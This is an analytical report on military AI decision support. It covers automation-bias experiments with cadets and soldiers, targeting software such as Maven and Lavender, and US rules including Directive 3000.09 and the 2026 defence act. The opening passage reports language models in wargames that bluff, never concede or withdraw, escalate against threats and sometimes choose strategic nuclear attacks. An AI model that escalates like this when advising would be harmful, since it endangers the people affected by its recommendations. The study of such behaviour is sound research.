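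The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines made a large difference. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models but only two of six with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of eight with a limit. These counts are small, and they are inferred from the reported percentages and totals. The effect is worth testing further because commanders are likely to want advice most when time is short. A model that seemed cautious in an unhurried trial might recommend something quite different when the prompt includes a deadline.

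These games differ greatly from advising a real commander. The models played leaders who had to choose, whereas an adviser listing options for someone else might include a withdrawal that it would not choose as a player. Every game also ended with a winner, but in a real crisis both sides can back down and be better off. Payne had no human experts play the same games, so the study cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have already tested newer models than Payne's, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

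Such simulations are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often advice would cause harm. If a model never chooses a concession in 21 games, a staff has reason to check whether the model's draft plans include any. To measure how the advice affects decisions, researchers would have to give it to some officers but not others and compare their choices. Laboratory tests of how people defer to machines come closer to that design.

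### When a commander should rely on them

The case for using these systems is strongest in routine, data-heavy work. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed two uses beyond targeting. One was ammunition resupply, because artillery units that find and hit targets faster also run out of shells faster. The other was the joint air tasking cycle, which matches aircraft, crews and weapons to missions and currently needs 72 hours of lead time. They expect software to let fewer people do this work faster and change plans more easily.

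The proposed resupply tools do not yet exist, and the hoped-for savings rest partly on the XVIII Airborne Corps' results with Maven, which are limited evidence for savings in resupply. But a resupply plan is easier to check than many other plans, because a staff can compare much of it with facts such as the number of shells and trucks and the hours on the road. If the plan puts 400 shells in a truck that carries 300, someone can find the mistake without knowing how the software works.

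CSET's 2025 guidance for commanders similarly distinguishes predictions that follow physical laws from predictions about people. Software can estimate when a convoy will run out of fuel far more reliably than whether an enemy general will retreat. CSET warns that accurate models do not exist for the second question and that no system can remove the uncertainty. A commander should therefore be wary of a plan that works only if the enemy reacts as the software predicts.

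Another question in the guidance is whether the data can support the conclusion. Wars are fairly rare and differ from one another, so there are few examples of combat to learn from. Sensors cover some places better than others, and an enemy will try to deceive them. When data are this scarce or skewed, traditional intelligence work may be more valuable because an analyst can draw on a wider understanding of the situation.

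CSET is concerned about how organisations behave, as well as individuals. A headquarters that believes its software can plan quickly may give its staff less time or fewer people, leaving nobody to notice a poor plan. It may also turn to the software in an emergency, when leaders are willing to take more risk and conditions are least like those it was tested in.

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use a system, train and formally qualify the operators, and regularly recertify the unit. It also proposes that units appoint a responsible AI officer to report problems and record errors by both software and users. These are reasonable precautions borrowed from military safety programmes, though CSET's summary includes no trial showing how much they reduce bad decisions.

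Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want command centres to use the new planning tools during real operations so that staff gain experience and developers get feedback. This could fit with CSET's precautions if the existing process continued alongside the software at first. An air staff could draft its usual 72-hour plan, have the software draft another from the same data, and record where the two plans differed and which assumptions proved wrong. It would then have evidence about the options that the staff and the software had each missed before it reduced the number of human planners.

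## Experiments on how soldiers treat machine advice

An air staff with its own plan and one from software must decide how far to trust each. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this choice by giving people a military task, showing them advice from a machine, and recording how they used it. Four such experiments give little support to the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. However, some of the results depend heavily on how the researchers counted errors, and none of the experiments closely reproduced the conditions of a working targeting cell.

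### Ten aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia). Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, based on a few features they had learned to look for. They first completed five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and were told whether they were right. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

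In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

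Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. To see whether knowledge of AI affected this, Horowitz and Kahn built an index from quiz questions about AI, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and everyday AI products. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25% for those in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

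The rise from 20% to 25% is modest, and the fall to 16% is based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 got both quiz questions fully right.

Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance, because someone who drops a wrong answer after correct advice has used the advice well. Participants identified an average of only 2.65 out of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing loses little by following advice. The curve therefore shows who listens to AI more, but not whether they listen too much, so the switching rates alone do not support Horowitz and Kahn's description of the peak as automation bias.

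People's confidence in their own ability also seemed to affect how often they switched answers. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. When the adviser was described as well tested, participants switched most often for the human analyst, but when it was still in testing, they switched more for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an algorithm still in testing to make fewer mistakes than an analyst at the same stage.

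### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offered them a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

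The error measurements cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture. The last row of the table comes from a separate statistical model.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
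| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what one would expect if they include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Including rounds with right advice, where this error is impossible, roughly halves the rate. The model used only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its figures are closer to how often people follow the AI when it is wrong, which is what a commander would want to know. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

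Even the higher figures probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. If a participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI gave the same answer, the participant could not switch to it, but the round still counted as one in which the participant had not followed the AI.

### How the study counted rejection

Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to match it. Anyone who kept their first answer therefore seems to have counted as rejecting the advice, including people who had already given the answer the AI recommended. The 44.4% and 45.1% may not show, then, that both groups rejected correct advice nearly half the time, which would be worrying in a military system.

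Most of the cadets' "rejections" were probably cases in which a cadet was right the first time and kept that answer. The numbers are hard to explain otherwise. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, the 229 rejections would be 89% of those 258 rounds, yet these cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

A rough correction is to exclude the rounds in which people already agreed with the correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they already agreed in about 199 of the 258 rounds. They rejected the advice in 30 of the other 59, or about half. The same calculation for the public, whose practice score was 52%, gives about 304 rejections in 382 disagreements, or 80%.

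These estimates are sensitive to the assumed accuracy, and actual accuracy was probably lower under timed conditions. If the cadets' first answers were right only 70% of the time, their rejection rate would rise to about 62%. Still, there could be a large difference in the cadets' favour despite the nearly identical published figures.

The correction also weakens the study's conclusion that participants were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This may still be true, but for the cadets the gap would shrink from 229 against 20 to about 30 against 20.

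### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped the cadets, though they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz said the results suggest that training could reduce automation bias. He added that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military at present.

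That article's headline overstates the finding, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets also differed from the public sample in nationality and sex: they attended an American academy and 28% were women, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 57% women. The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used an AI chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had changed little in those three years, but this seems doubtful for people under 26 with a university education.

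In the study's model, scores on the AI index did not predict errors, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft, or may have tried harder. The difference between the groups remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The study is more useful as evidence against the idea that future officers are especially deferential to machines. Cadets over-relied on AI less than the public did, contrary to one of the study's hypotheses, which was based partly on the military's desire for faster decisions. In the survey, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

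### A replica targeting system in Israel

Serving personnel might behave differently from students, especially with a system closer to those their own army uses. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, tested this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting for the experiments. In the basic design, participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI or human analysts, according to the project's description in University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

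Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially if the strike was expected to cause a lot of civilian harm. The team found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

The second experiment added features meant to explain the AI's recommendation. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wrote that participants saw three points of source data for each strike. According to the abstract, this reduced the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. Both could be true if the remaining difference was too small to be statistically significant.

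Of the four experiments, this one has the strongest sample, because its participants were military personnel. The system they used also resembled a real one. But the published summaries report how often participants approved strikes without giving the share of proposed targets that were correct. If the human analysts were more reliable, or participants had good reason to think so, preferring them would be sensible and not count as algorithm aversion.

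Officers may rely too much on both sources even if they approve fewer of the AI's proposed strikes than of the human analysts'. If they approved 95% of the analysts' proposals and 85% of the AI's, and only 70% of the targets in each group were valid, the comparison would show aversion to the AI, but the officers would still be approving far too many of its targets. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the approval rates, so it is hard to say how much scrutiny the AI's targets received.

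The greater caution about strikes with high expected civilian harm is easier to defend. Killing one person by mistake is terrible, but an officer has far more reason to want better evidence when a mistake would kill 20. An officer who wants stronger evidence before acting on the machine's advice in such cases may be weighing the consequences properly. It would be more worrying if officers did not hold human analysts, who also make mistakes, to the same standard.

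### Australian trainees and on-screen labels

In the other studies, participants received a recommendation or an intelligence assessment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a narrower output, the box and label that computer vision puts on a video. They ran simulations with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024.

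Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which actors played strangers near the team, and could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels and the rest had none.

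The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision. In the first series, the object the stranger carried mattered much more. The published estimates imply that, in the clearer clips, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. These percentages are approximate because they are converted from the study's model, but they show that correct labels could have prevented many errors.

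Dobos and colleagues offer several explanations. They had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored them altogether. People tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. A trainee who thinks a stranger is aiming a rifle also has little time to consider why the label reads "camera".

The labels may have had an effect even though the analysis found no significant one. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the analysis divided by series and picture quality. In the clearer clips of the first series, for example, the margin of error on correct labels allowed a shift of about ten percentage points in either direction for a decision that would otherwise be a toss-up, which would matter a great deal to someone holding a camera.

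The result applies mainly when a person can see what the machine is describing. A gunner looking at a video can form an opinion without the label, but an officer who receives a person's score, based on years of phone records, has nothing comparable to look at.

### Why real operations may be different

The experimental results are hard to reconcile with accounts from real operations. One Israeli intelligence officer described himself as a stamp of approval for Lavender's targets, and officials have said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven before the strike on Minab. Those accounts come from a few people, some of whom have an interest in blaming the software. But the experiments also left out many of the conditions that would make a person stop checking a machine's advice.

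The aircraft task put participants under time pressure, but only in short bursts. In the nine-country study, participants switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined the shorter time limit with the most heavily obscured pictures, so it is impossible to tell from this figure how much of the effect was due to time.

Each cadet judged only ten aircraft after the practice rounds, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Israeli software produced 100 targets in a day in 2021, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). An officer who reviewed 100 targets in a ten-hour shift would have six minutes for each and would match each cadet's total in the first hour.

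**Habituation**, the gradual loss of attention to something familiar, takes more than ten rounds to develop and requires a machine that is usually right. In the aircraft task, about half the advice was wrong, whereas Lavender reportedly got 90% of a sample right. Earlier research found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software, so the aircraft task may have been a poor way to produce such errors.

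Some evidence of habituation comes from outside the armed forces. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using large language models spend less and less time checking the results. This fits the account of the US Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept" on Maven's suggestions. A 12-minute survey at the start would have recorded his scepticism but not the later change in his behaviour.

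The aircraft task did not test the effect of rank. Participants answered alone, with no superior to question why they had approved so few targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior leaders would then be at fault. They propose testing this with teams in a laboratory. In one version, half the teams would have a commander who sets a quota, and the other half would have one who praises well-founded refusals. All teams would use the same software, with the same errors.

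None of the studies appears to have tested fatigue either. A person can reject bad advice at the start of a shift but accept it ten hours later. To measure this, researchers would need to follow the same people through several shifts, ideally including nights.

Participants also knew they were in a study and that nobody would die, which could bias the results in either direction. People may check more carefully when researchers are watching, but they may also take a survey less seriously than a real strike. In a real targeting cell, fear of killing civilians could make an officer more cautious than the participants, but fear of letting an attacker escape could make the same officer approve more strikes.

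The most important gap in these experiments may be errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Participants in the aircraft task could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not measure what people do when the machine gives none. Yet officials described this error at Central Command, where some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

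Software can also narrow the options before anyone considers them. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. The commander may examine that building carefully and still miss a better option that the software left out. Even a perfect score in the aircraft task would be weak evidence that someone could avoid this problem, because the participants always knew which aircraft they had to judge.

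The experiments and the reports from operations can therefore both be right. An officer may distrust an algorithm and still approve its targets quickly because the procedure specifies a quick check, the queue is long and a superior wants results. Telling this officer about automation bias would not help much, but fewer targets, more reviewers or a different procedure might.

### Training and stated confidence

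Training is the remedy with the most support from the people who run military programmes, but the evidence for it is indirect. The West Point result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of any course. The nine-country study also gives a reason to be careful with short courses. If people with a little knowledge of AI defer to it most, an hour's introduction could make a complete novice defer to it more. This is speculative, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

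An academy could easily test whether an AI course changes how cadets treat machine advice. It could randomly assign cadets to take the course in the autumn or the spring, and give them all the same task in the winter. Ideally, the course would include practice with a system that makes realistic mistakes, since knowing how machine learning works may not help someone spot a bad detection in an image. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the effect lasted.

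Telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested affects how often they switch. According to Kahn and colleagues, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The matched public sample switched about equally often under either description. In the full nine-country sample, the effect was statistically clear but small, at less than two percentage points for AI advice. People with little trust in AI mostly ignored the description.

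(The study's switching rates are not entirely consistent. Its summary table gives overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice those in its discussion of the results, and the reason for the difference is not obvious.)

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, meaning that their trust matched the system's reliability. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in real life, but the researchers varied the description and the accuracy of the advice independently, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, and the same habit could mislead them if the claim were out of date. A system tested extensively in the desert could also be truthfully described as well tested and still fail in snow.

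The cadets saw only a general statement about testing. Defense One says they looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, but a confidence indicator applies to a single output, such as an 85% chance that a vehicle is a tank. The experiment therefore cannot show whether soldiers would use percentages well, or whether they would treat 85% as near certainty after seeing it a hundred times.

### Explanations and judging first

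The Israeli study offers the best military evidence on explanations. If the reader's description is correct, participants saw some of the data behind a recommendation, which is more useful than a technical explanation of the model. An officer who sees the data can ask whether a phone intercept is recent or whether two reports come from the same source, but can do little with a statement that certain features contributed most to a score.

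*Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations as well as less aversion. This partly answers a concern from Romeo and Conti's review of earlier studies, that explanations often make people more accepting of a system without making them more accurate. The answer would be stronger if participants had also become more likely to reject a bad target. A direct test would include recommendations based on visibly flawed data, such as a two-year-old address, and count how many participants noticed the flaw.

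Explanations can also leave out relevant evidence. If a system has 40 pieces of data about a person and displays only three that support an attack, an officer who reads all three carefully may become more confident without being better informed. Displaying the strongest evidence against the recommendation as well could reduce this risk, though none of the four experiments seems to have tested this.

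Another possible safeguard is to have people judge for themselves before they see the machine's advice. Everyone in the aircraft task did this, which may have helped keep over-reliance low, since people who have committed to an answer are often reluctant to change it. That reluctance could also lead them to reject good advice. No group saw the advice first, so neither aircraft study can show how much difference the order made. Researchers could easily find out by running the task again and randomly varying the order.

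Judging first is practical for an image or a single target file. An analyst could label a vehicle before the software's box appears, and the system could send any disagreement to a second analyst. Judging first would not work for a system that searches a whole population, because nobody can form an independent view of a million people before seeing a list. An officer could still read a listed person's records before seeing the score. That would take much longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each person, so a force that adopted the rule would have to accept fewer targets or find more reviewers.

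### Whether more acceptance means better decisions

Reducing aversion to machine advice helps only if people accept more of the right recommendations without also accepting many more of the wrong ones. In the hypothetical example below, 80 of 100 proposed targets are correct, and two different explanations each raise the number of approvals from 65 to 80.

| | Total approved | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
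|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Explanation that helps officers spot errors | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Explanation that only persuades them | 80 | 65 | 15 |

A study that recorded only approvals could not distinguish these explanations, although one cuts the number of wrong strikes by more than half and the other triples it. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, since someone can often look again at a wrongly rejected target, but a wrong approval may kill people within minutes.

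Horowitz and Kahn come closest to measuring the quality of people's decisions. In their appendix, they look at rounds in which taking the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Few participants had that much background, so the upper figure is uncertain. But it suggests that people who know more about AI may become better at telling when to take its advice, even though they change their answers less often.

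## United States rules and who enforces them

Rules can require an officer to check a target whether or not the officer trusts the software that proposed it. The United States has detailed rules of this kind for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. For software that only makes recommendations, commanders work mostly under the rules that apply to any attack: the law of war, the rules of engagement for the operation, and targeting doctrine.

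### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

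The design of both kinds must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up such ambiguities when it revised the text. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service says the phrase does not require manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes her example of a person who assesses the area and decides to deploy a weapon that can then operate by itself.

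Other requirements are more concrete. The services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and test any later changes to it. They must also certify that operators have the right training and have lawyers review the weapon. The display must show operators the weapon's status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. Once the weapon is in use, its owners must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

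Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces receive them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for supervised systems would probably cover a cruiser's Aegis system that fired automatically at incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

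The directive may already have changed. President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline.

### Why advisory software falls outside it

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume it preserves human judgement, although it shapes the options before a person decides.

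The directive's scope is not entirely clear. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and prioritise the ones selected. Maven does similar work. The directive applies when a Patriot battery performs these functions, but probably not when Maven performs them on a separate screen and sends the result to a launcher, even though a wrong label could do the same harm.

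A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a closely connected system is part of the weapon. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate dictionary, and Palantir has described software that sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. Classifying Maven as semi-autonomous would make testing, training, monitoring and legal review mandatory, but Maven would still be exempt from the senior review.

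Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to add rules written for advisory software. They propose naming one accountable person for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target, keeping records that auditors can read, and requiring a legal review of the software. They also want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting.

That last proposal would take a lot of staff time. If 1,000 targets each went through three stages and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. A force without enough reviewers would have to attack fewer targets in a day. The rule would also need to define "carefully", since a commander under pressure could decide that a 20-second check was enough.

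### The case that existing law is enough

The opposing view is that the law already regulates the decision to attack, whatever tool the commander used. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual similarly treats the rules on attacks with autonomous weapons as obligations on people, not on equipment. A commander must do what is feasible to verify a target, whether the information came from a prisoner, a photograph or an algorithm. Doctrine sets out how staffs should do this, and commanders are accountable for the forces under them.

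A special rule for AI could do harm if it led officers to examine algorithmic suggestions closely but accept older files because people had written them. The wrong entry for the school in Minab came from a database that dates from the 1980s, and a rule triggered only by machine learning might not have applied to it. A rule requiring a recent image of every planned target would have addressed the error more directly.

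This argument is persuasive about who is responsible but less persuasive about prevention. The duty to take feasible precautions does not specify how many mistakes a detector may make before a unit should stop using it, or how much time a reviewer needs. US doctrine also makes vetting optional. Holding a commander responsible afterwards requires someone to establish what happened, and the Pentagon still has not published its Minab investigation. Existing law covers the commander's decision but leaves the quality of the software largely to the people who buy and run it.

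### The Pentagon's principles and its AI strategy

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that cover its AI more broadly than the directive does. People must use AI with appropriate judgement and remain responsible for it, and the department must take steps to minimise unintended bias. Staff must understand the technology well enough to use it and be able to audit its data and methods. Each system must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

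The requirement for well-defined uses is relevant to Minab, where some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and Palantir said that this was not the company's responsibility. The principles set no error rates or penalties. They seem to remain in force, since the 2023 directive incorporates them and Congress told the Pentagon in December 2025 to assess whether its AI models comply with its ethical principles.

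Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 emphasises speed instead. Basumallik and colleagues quote its lines "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

The memo's argument is reasonable, since slow adoption can also do harm if analysts without good software miss an attack or misidentify a building. But the memo makes it harder for a programme manager to justify delaying a release for more tests. If a new detector works well in the desert but nobody has tested it in snow, "speed wins" is an argument for releasing it anyway.

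### Rules for intelligence agencies

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Intelligence agencies do have some newer duties under the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which took effect in December 2025.

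Section 6602 requires the heads of these agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. Section 6603 requires testing standards for publicly available models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes these provisions as a high-level overview and warns that models may misread context in languages other than English and therefore mark the wrong people as threats. An agency's tests would need to cover, for example, the kind of slang that Israeli software failed to interpret before October 2023.

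President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, came with a framework that banned some uses of AI. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticizes the replacement for promising to respect constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to do so. According to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office must write a new governance policy. It is unclear whether they have finished it, and therefore which uses, if any, are now banned.

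### The 2026 defence act

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the act's main AI sections. None of the sections it describes specifies who must approve a target that software has proposed, or what that person must check. The summary is selective, so other sections of the act may address this.

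Section 1535 comes closest. It creates a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, whose tasks include developing a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no dedicated staff or budget and must meet only quarterly. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

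Section 1533 matters more for systems already in use. It requires a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's models, covering performance, testing, security and ethics. The method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Maven could therefore go without this assessment until January 2028, 22 months after the Minab strike.

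Congress set no minimum level of performance that a system must reach to pass. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a specialised tool that 50 targeting officers use might not, even if it has more influence over who is killed than an office chatbot with 100,000 users. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

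Congress gets far more information about autonomous weapons. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, and to state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and to give a briefing after any change to the directive. These duties all follow the directive's definitions, so they probably give Congress no information about software that only recommends.

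### Bills and drafts for 2027

Several members of Congress proposed broader rules in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) says the act would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". Responsible Statecraft quotes looser wording, which bars autonomous weapons from killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" and leaves the same room for interpretation as the directive.

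Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, comes closer to covering Maven. It would let AI support but not replace human judgement in "high-consequence decisions", which include "lethal targeting support", according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). Critics objected that the bill would prohibit military AI, but one commentator told Responsible Statecraft that this description was misleading. The bill would presumably still allow software that ranks targets for an officer, but it might not allow a system whose users approve everything it recommends.

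In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Republican majority accepted the rules, although they largely follow a Democratic bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft requires commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force involving autonomous weapons or other AI. The House draft is less detailed and gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy.

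| Measure | What it would require | Would it cover software that only recommends? | Last stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Human judgement and supervision before an autonomous weapon kills | Probably not | In a Senate committee, spring 2026 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Human judgement in high-consequence decisions | Yes, if it supports lethal targeting | Introduced, June 2026 |
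| Senate draft of the 2027 act | "Ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force | Probably, where it contributes to lethal force | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| House draft of the 2027 act | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | Possibly, since it mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" | Draft, July 2026 |

It is unclear which of these provisions Congress had kept by December 2026. The Lobby News' *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* recorded no vote on Slotkin's bill and no matching House bill. Her proposals may still have survived, because she told reporters that she expected them to become part of the larger defence bill, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The Senate draft covers the same three subjects.

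Putting "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would protect the standard from being changed by a defense secretary, who can rewrite a directive but not a statute. But it would not settle how much judgment is appropriate, and a commander could claim that a quick approval meets the standard. The House's requirement to identify the responsible people is narrower but easier to check, because it only requires looking for names in a record.

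Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 raised the problem of quick approvals. Oliverio reports that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The warning applies to current practice and to most of these legal proposals, which rely on a person's judgement or approval. A law could instead require evidence of checking, such as the date of the latest image or the name of a second source. The hearing did not change any rule.

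### Who can enforce the rules

During an operation, the chain of command has the most direct power to stop a strike. A military lawyer can advise that an attack would be unlawful, but the commander decides. The quality of that advice depends on the information in the target file and on whether the lawyer feels able to object. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The dismissals give other lawyers a reason to be cautious about objecting, though they don't show that legal advice on any particular strike got worse.

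The programme office can change the software itself. Maven's is the Chief Digital and AI Office, which can order a new warning or withdraw a bad detector for every user at once. The head of that office also leads the team that will assess the Pentagon's AI models under Section 1533, so he will be partly responsible for judging a system his own office runs. His staff know Maven well, which should help them find faults, but an outside assessor would have less reason to protect the programme.

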